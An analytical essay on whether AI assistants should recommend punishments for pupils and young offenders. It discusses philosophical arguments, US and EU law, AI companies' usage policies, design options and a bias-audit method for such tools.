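Duff doesn't discuss AI or schools, but the theory fits the swearing pupil well. When the principal tells him that he wronged his teacher, he might reply, "She called me stupid first." A chatbot could produce a sensible response, but it isn't a member of the school, and nobody can hold it to account for getting the answer wrong. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* makes a similar point about courts, where a human judge can address an offender as one moral agent to another. According to Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, Brennan-Marquez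 and Henderson also think that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves.

This is a strong case against automatic punishment but a much weaker one against advice, because a principal who has read a recommendation can still listen to the boy and explain the punishment in her own words. She remains answerable if his reply could change her mind. If she has already settled on three days because the assistant recommended it, she is only announcing her decision when they meet. So it matters a great deal whether she asks the assistant before or after she talks to the boy.

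People also dispute whether the punishment itself has to express condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* sets out the objection that a formal conviction could do so without any further burden. If so, the amount of punishment could come from any source, including an assistant. For example, a driver who gets a fixed fine still understands that speeding is wrong, even though nobody considered how much that particular driver should pay.

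Duff would answer that a suitable punishment gives the message a material form and lets the offender make amends. If so, the kind of punishment matters more than the exact amount. An assistant that looks up how many hours of detention the code allows does little harm, but one that chooses between detention and an apology has taken over part of the moral judgment. Someone who thinks punishment exists only to prevent misbehaviour won't be persuaded by this argument and will ask which advice prevents more of it.

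### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq questions whether a human decision is more respectful than a machine's. A defendant in a crowded court may face a powerful stranger who ranks him in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes him, and an impersonal machine might be less humiliating. This argument seems fair for busy courts but less convincing for a good principal, who knows the boy and will see him again tomorrow.

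Huq also argues that letting people override a machine often adds errors, and cites studies in which racial gaps grew after *Booker* gave judges more freedom. But the evidence on *Booker* and race is mixed. Huq's other examples, in which officials' overrides made risk predictions less accurate, support the argument better.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Calibration means that predictions match what later happens, so it doesn't apply to a recommended suspension. Huq accepts that machines shouldn't be used where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision involves morally charged judgements. Choosing a punishment usually involves such judgements, so Huq's article supports machine predictions much better than it supports recommended punishments.

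Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, whether its purpose was accuracy or dignity, but concludes instead that the law should find other ways to foster human agency, because putting a person in the loop isn't enough.

### What nobody told the assistant

Huq discusses a case that shows why people want a human to listen. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

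Huq gives several reasons why cases like this don't justify a general right to human review. Undeserving people will appeal too, and reviewers will wrongly believe some of them. Wealth or education may determine who appeals. If the law fixes in advance which facts count, a person's other reasons are irrelevant. And if a system often lacks important facts, it's better to improve its data than to correct one case at a time.

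Some of this carries over to schools. If the code gives a detention for the third late arrival, all that matters is whether the pupil was late three times. But how serious swearing is depends on provocation and tone. Better data wouldn't help much, because no dataset records what the teacher said just before the boy swore. The assistant will know that only if someone asks the boy and types in his answer.

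In many cases, therefore, the assistant receives only the accuser's account, but this is not inevitable. A school could require the pupil's account before anyone asks for a recommendation. The principal would still control the wording, and "he claims she insulted him" may lead to different advice from "he said she insulted him". Letting the pupil check what the principal had typed would help. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, and a school could extend the idea to the facts behind a recommendation.

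This objection applies to advice almost as much as to automatic decisions. A principal's approval makes up for the absence of the boy's side only if she has heard him herself and is willing to reject the recommendation.

### Who takes the blame for a recommendation

The worry that officials will shift responsibility to software applies mainly when the software gives advice. If it suspends a pupil automatically, there is no principal to say she only followed its recommendation.

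AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool recommend rulings in unemployment appeals, based on the hearing transcript and evidence. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. An official called a referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. A referee who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee would remain formally responsible for the ruling, but agreeing would be quicker and would attract less attention.

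A recommendation doesn't always have this effect, and some protection from blame can be useful. Albright thinks it helped Kentucky's judges release people. A principal might use a mild recommendation to resist an angry parent who wants another child expelled. Harsh advice is more dangerous, because the principal can end a conversation by saying "the system recommended five days" when she ought to give her own reasons.

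### Why childhood changes the balance

If a principal says that a boy is fifteen, an assistant can recommend something milder than it would for an adult. But it can't take account of whether he understood what he was doing, what has happened at home this week or what worked last time unless someone tells it. His principal may know these things, but a juvenile court judge who meets him for ten minutes may not, so the objection also applies to hurried human decisions.

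Some philosophers think punishment should teach the offender why the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the complaint that this is too paternalistic, because the state restricts people's liberty for their own moral benefit. That complaint is much weaker in a school, where teaching children how to behave is part of the job. Another objection is that many offenders already know they did wrong but acted on impulse. This is probably true of many teenagers who swear at a teacher. In those cases, the principal needs to find out why the student lost his temper more than she needs advice on how many days the punishment should last.

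| Consideration | Stronger for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Children | The pupil and the principal have a continuing relationship, and she is meant to teach him |
| Hearing both sides | Children | A pupil may explain himself badly and usually has no lawyer to help |
| Individual knowledge | Children | Children of the same age differ in maturity, and they change quickly |
| Milder responses | Children | Schools have many ways to respond without punishing |
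| Consistency between officials | Adults | A difference between two judges can mean years in prison |

### Three cases

Suppose the fifteen-year-old admits swearing at his teacher, it is his first incident, and the code allows either a conference or a detention. An assistant could make principals only slightly more consistent, because the code already limits them to two options. The choice between those depends largely on the boy's explanation and on whether he is willing to put things right with his teacher. The assistant might usefully suggest an apology, but there is little reason to let it pick the punishment.

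In the second case, two boys have been fighting, no adult saw it, and each says the other threw the first punch. An assistant can't recommend a fair punishment until the principal decides what happened, and it shouldn't recommend a compromise. Suppose starting a fight deserves five days' suspension, self-defence deserves none, and the principal is 60 per cent sure that one boy started it. Multiplying five days by 0.6 gives three days, but he deserves either five or none, so three is certain to be wrong.

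The assistant could still point out where the two accounts conflict and suggest what to ask other pupils. A recommendation is easier to justify once the principal has settled the facts, since it might help her punish similar fights alike. She should probably not see it earlier, because knowing that one boy faces five days could influence which story she believes.

In the third case, a fourteen-year-old girl has taken a pair of headphones from a shop. She admits it and has no record, and a probation officer must advise the court. The arguments for a recommendation are strongest here, because the facts aren't in dispute, courts see many similar cases, and an auditor could easily test the assistant by changing the girl's name. If the assistant recommended that she return the headphones, apologise and stay out of court, most people would probably think that sensible.

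But a published rule that keeps first-time minor thefts out of court would give the same result, and neither her name nor the officer's choice of adjectives could affect it. The assistant improves on the rule only if it considers details such as pressure from an older friend. It then depends on the officer to discover those details and describe them fairly, so the objection about missing information applies again.

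An assistant's recommendation of a punishment would be easier to defend if the thief were a 35-year-old with a lawyer who could challenge it. The court would have less reason to consider the thief's maturity, and a standard fine might seem fairer than a penalty that depended on the judge. But the court doesn't need an assistant to set a standard fine, because a published list of penalties would be enough.

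## What rules allow, and narrower tasks an assistant could do

As of December 2026, few rules stop a school from asking an assistant to name a punishment. The rules for courts are stricter, but most only require a human to make the final decision. An assistant could do some narrower tasks that leave the choice of punishment to the official, though bias can enter those too.

### A pupil's right to reply

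The main legal protection for American pupils is much older than AI assistants. In 1971 a high school in Columbus, Ohio, suspended Dwight Lopez after a disturbance in the lunchroom. Lopez said he had been a bystander, and nobody gave him a hearing. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a public school must do three things before it suspends a pupil for up to ten days:

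1. Tell the pupil what he is accused of.
2. Explain the evidence if he denies it.
3. Let him give his side of the story.

A school can remove a dangerous pupil at once, but must then hear the pupil's side as soon as it can. Longer suspensions may require more formal procedures.

This requirement is easy to meet. The conversation can take place minutes after the incident, and the pupil has no general right to a lawyer or to call witnesses. The principal could get a recommendation before hearing the boy and still comply. The ruling also gives little protection to a pupil who faces only a detention. But the Court's reasoning applies well to assistants. The Court pointed out that people who impose discipline often rely on others' reports and advice, and that the facts are often in dispute.

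Federal policy on racial gaps in school discipline changed in 2025. In April, President Trump signed an executive order, *Reinstating Common Sense School Discipline Policies*, which told the Department of Education to issue new guidance on discipline and race. The order rejected the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can count as discrimination if it harms one racial group more than others without good reason. In December, the Justice Department removed that theory from its own civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

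If an assistant recommends suspension for Darnell and detention for Greg on the same facts, it is treating them differently by race, which is much closer to what federal civil rights law forbids under either policy. Federal enforcement is now less likely if the assistant instead applies a neutral rule that happens to suspend more Black pupils. The order doesn't stop a district from counting its suspensions by race.

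### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, the evaluation of learning, decisions about the right level of education, and the detection of cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, so an assistant that only recommends detentions and suspensions would probably fall outside it. This reading fits one of the Commission's examples, in which software that watches corridors and the cafeteria for bullying isn't high-risk under the education heading because the pupils aren't taking a test.

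Oddly, the EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it uses test results, behavioural assessments and teachers' comments to recommend a special education placement, but probably not if it recommends sending the same child home for a week. The Act does ban systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that judged from a pupil's face whether he was sorry would probably be illegal.

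The rules cover courts more fully. A tool is high-risk if it is meant to help a judge interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. This includes software that drafts judgments or suggests an outcome based on similar cases. A promise that the judge will make the final decision doesn't change the classification. An ordinary search engine for case law isn't high-risk, and a developer can claim an exemption for a tool that only checks a judge's finished draft for missed facts. The European Commission also thinks that some court-appointed experts, possibly including social services, act on the court's behalf. An assistant that helped them write a report on a young offender might therefore be high-risk too.

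High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intended, so a general chatbot that a judge opens on her own initiative may not count. But a court that repurposes a general tool can take on the developer's duties. The EU's draft guidelines on classification aren't binding, though Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

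None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For the uses described here, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some older systems that public authorities use have until August 2030 to comply.

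The Act's article on human oversight is unusual because it names automation bias. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, developers must enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, especially when it gives recommendations. Awareness is a weak remedy if officials can't tell which recommendations are wrong, which seems to have been the Los Angeles caseworkers' problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act focuses too much on developers to deal properly with design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. For example, a developer's on-screen warning may not help a judge whose court allows only five minutes per case.

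### What "a human decides" means in Virginia

Virginia requires a human to make the final decision at every stage from pre-trial detention to parole. The Code of Virginia doesn't ban AI recommendations, but it lets defendants challenge them in any way the law already permits. Because it refers to "criminal offenders", it's unclear whether it applies to juvenile cases, and it doesn't cover schools.

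An earlier version of Virginia's law barred decisions that rested "solely" on an AI recommendation (Virginia General Assembly, 2025). The final law requires only "the involvement of a human decision-maker". Under the earlier wording, a defendant could have argued that a judge who copied the recommended sentence had no reasons of her own. That judge seems to comply with the final law, because she was involved. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Rules for Generative AI Use* repeat the statute for everyone who works in the state's courts.

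Duties like this can be hard to enforce against an individual judge. According to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide*, a federal court in Nevada dismissed the central claim in a suit alleging that a state judge had delegated her ruling to AI, holding in August 2026 that judicial immunity barred the claim. Immunity doesn't prevent an appeal of the ruling, but an appeal is difficult if nobody recorded what the AI recommended.

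### What the AI companies allow

AI companies' own policies are sometimes stricter than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its models to "make or suggest" decisions in criminal justice, including decisions to charge, detain or sentence someone. A probation officer would therefore break the policy by giving Claude, Anthropic's assistant, Laughlin's suggested prompt for a pre-sentence report with sentencing recommendations. Courts can still use Claude for legal research. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

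Anthropic's policy lists suspending or expelling a student as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the student must be told that AI was involved. The list doesn't mention detention. The policy exempts internal drafting and summaries that aren't the final recommendation. A principal could therefore have Claude turn rough notes into a formal report without telling the student, even if the report's wording influenced the decision to suspend him more than any later advice did.

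The policy is harder to apply to juvenile courts. Many American states treat juvenile cases as formally civil, and the policy allows recommendations in civil cases with review and disclosure. But a juvenile court that orders a boy into custody for robbery is doing something very like criminal sentencing, where the policy bars recommendations.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in education, law and law enforcement without human review. Law enforcement uses also need the company's approval. The policies forbid predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific. It bans automated decisions in high-risk areas that materially harm people's rights if they are made without human supervision. It lists "legal" as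 an example of a high-risk area, but not education or criminal justice.

| Company | Recommending a suspension to a principal | Recommending a sentence to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure to the pupil | Prohibited |
| OpenAI | Apparently allowed with human review | Apparently allowed with human review, but law enforcement uses need approval |
| Google | Apparently allowed with human supervision | Apparently allowed with human supervision |

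These policies bind the people who use the models, but they don't show how a model will answer. A company may not know that a question about "a student" will lead to a real suspension. Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

### Advice for schools

Common Sense Media advises against using AI for behaviour plans, progress reports and the legal plans that support pupils with disabilities. For schools that use it anyway, the organisation recommends extra scrutiny and closer oversight of new teachers. It also sees some value in "friction", meaning points where the software makes people stop and evaluate what it has written.

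The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) approaches the problem through purchasing, because many districts can't check a vendor's claims themselves. It proposes six measures:

- statewide rules for buying AI
- impact assessments for high-risk systems
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing tools in schools
- continued monitoring after purchase, with a plan for incidents
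- state technical help for districts, and ways to hold vendors accountable
- training for superintendents and other senior staff

States could adopt most of this without waiting for Congress. The memo warns that AI in discipline may break civil rights law, particularly when biased historical data produce disparate impacts. Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact claims, which makes state purchasing rules more important. But those rules can't control a principal's use of a free chatbot on her phone.

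### Six ways to design the assistant

An assistant can help with a discipline case without choosing the punishment. The six designs below run from the least directive to the most.

| What the assistant does | How bias could still enter | What record would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the applicable rule | Someone typed a harsher category for the same words | The teacher's original account, next to the category and the rule quoted |
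| Lists missing facts and asks for the pupil's side | It asks some pupils about gangs and others about stress | Every question it asked, and the answers |
| Sets out all permitted responses without ranking them | It leaves out a mild option, or its order and wording favour a harsh one | The list as shown, compared with the code |
| Checks a draft decision against similar past cases | Past decisions were biased, or it picks unsuitable comparisons | The cases it chose, and the decision before and after the check |
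| Proposes support only | Some groups get worse support, or get it on top of a suspension | The support suggested, the support delivered and any sanction |
| Names one sanction | Any of the above, plus bias in the advice and in who follows it | The official's earlier decision, the advice, the final decision and the reason |

An assistant can quote the code accurately and still be unfair in which category it picks, since the same words could count as "bad language" or "insubordination". It could instead show the principal both rules next to the boy's exact words and ask which one fits. It should also link to the official text, because a language model can misquote a rule.

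The assistant usually gets only the accuser's account, and asking for missing facts addresses that problem more directly. It could ask what the boy said, what happened just before and how he explains it. It could also ask whether he has a disability plan, since US law limits long removals for behaviour that a disability caused. A fixed list would ensure that every pupil got the same questions, but a paper form could do that too. An assistant improves on the form only if it asks useful follow-up questions, such as why the teacher and a witness disagree about who spoke first, but these questions are the most open to bias.

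A full list of permitted responses shows a principal options she may have forgotten. But the Southern district that Lee and colleagues studied had 47 responses, and few principals would read all of them for each incident. If the assistant shortens the list, it is already recommending some responses over others. The district could instead write one short list for each offence and have the assistant show it in the same order every time.

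Checking a draft works best when the assistant gives figures to the principal and leaves the conclusion to her. Suppose she drafts a one-day suspension for a first incident of swearing, and the assistant finds 40 similar cases, of which 30 ended in a conference, 8 in detention and 2 in suspension. She may have a good reason to be stricter, but she now knows her decision is unusual. If she had called the incident "insubordination", the assistant would have found different cases and might have made the suspension look normal. The check will also make harshness look ordinary if her school has always been harsh with one group, so the comparison should include other schools.

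A district could set the check to flag only drafts that are harsher than usual. That would avoid pushing a lenient principal towards punishment, but it would miss bias that takes the form of leniency towards a favoured group.

Support-only advice avoids recommending a harmful punishment, but it can still be unfair. Common Sense Media found racial differences in behaviour plans, not in suspensions. A district should therefore check which students actually saw a counsellor, because an assistant can easily suggest counselling for more students than counsellors have time to see.

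An assistant that recommends a single sanction needs the most detailed record. If a district allows this design, the software could withhold its recommendation until the official has entered the student's account and her own provisional decision. It could also block any sanction the code doesn't permit.

Nobody seems to have compared all six designs in one experiment. The table orders them by how strongly each steers the official, but a less directive design could still do more harm if it relied on a biased referral.

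### An audit from the referral to the sanction

The audit should start before any real pupil is involved, with paired tests of the exact product and settings the school will use. The test files should be real past referrals, including vague ones about defiance, with identifying details removed. Testers should vary the names, labels and quoted dialect. They should also give the assistant rough notes and compare the reports it writes.

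The test has to be large enough. Suppose the assistant recommends suspension for 20 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of answers needed in each group is about:

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. Reaching 1,090 answers could mean using 55 referrals with 20 repeats each. But the formula treats every answer as independent, and 20 answers about one referral reveal little about the next, so more referrals with fewer repeats would be better. Collecting that many answers from principals would take years, but an assistant can produce them in hours. The district should set the largest gap it will accept before it sees the results, publish the counts and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

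Once the assistant is in use, the software should keep a log of each case:

1. The teacher's first account, word for word, and the category, with any later change to either.
2. The pupil's account, and whether the principal heard it before or after the advice.
3. The exact question, the assistant's answer and the version of the model.
4. The principal's provisional decision and her final one.
5. Her reason, whether she agreed with the advice or overrode it.
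6. The result of any appeal.

The log must include cases that the principal dropped. It should also record the pupil's race, sex and disability status, stored where neither the principal nor the assistant has access to them. European organisations have often been unsure whether they may process such data. The European Union's July regulation now allows them to do so to detect bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

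The district can then compare groups at each stage. Here is an invented year of swearing incidents in a district with 1,000 pupils in each group:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group A's rate relative to group B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers refer an incident | 200 | 100 | 2 times |
| The category is "insubordination" | 100 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 1.67 times |
| The assistant recommends suspension | 50 of 100 | 15 of 30 | Equal |
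| The principal follows that advice | 45 of 50 | 9 of 15 | 1.5 times |

If principals suspend nobody else, group A has 45 suspensions and group B has 9, a ratio of 5 to 1 (2 × 1.67 × 1 × 1.5). The assistant treats both groups alike at its stage, so replacing it with a fairer one would not change this ratio. The district would do better to examine why teachers refer group A more often, who picks the category, and why principals reject the advice mainly for group B.

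None of these ratios proves bias, because the incidents may have differed. The district can use the log to decide which files to read. Reviewers could take a sample of first accounts, hide the pupils' names and choose a category for each. If they choose "insubordination" equally often for both groups, the district would need to explain why the original categories differed.

Referrals are the hardest stage to audit because no file exists for an incident that a teacher let pass. In secondary schools, though, the same pupils have several teachers, so a district can compare how often each teacher refers them. If one refers group A pupils far more often than the others do, the district has a reason to visit that classroom, although pupils can behave differently in different lessons.

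The district also can't learn from logs what principals would have done without the assistant. To find out, it could introduce the assistant at half its schools, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Randomising by school is safer than by case, because a principal may apply what she learns from the advice to cases where she gets none. Many schools would have to take part, because each has few suspensions and one new principal can change a school's figures.

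The audit needs someone with authority to switch the assistant off. That person shouldn't work for the vendor, and the district should decide in advance what audit result would lead to a pause. Parents should be able to see their own child's log, including the facts the principal typed in, in time to correct them.
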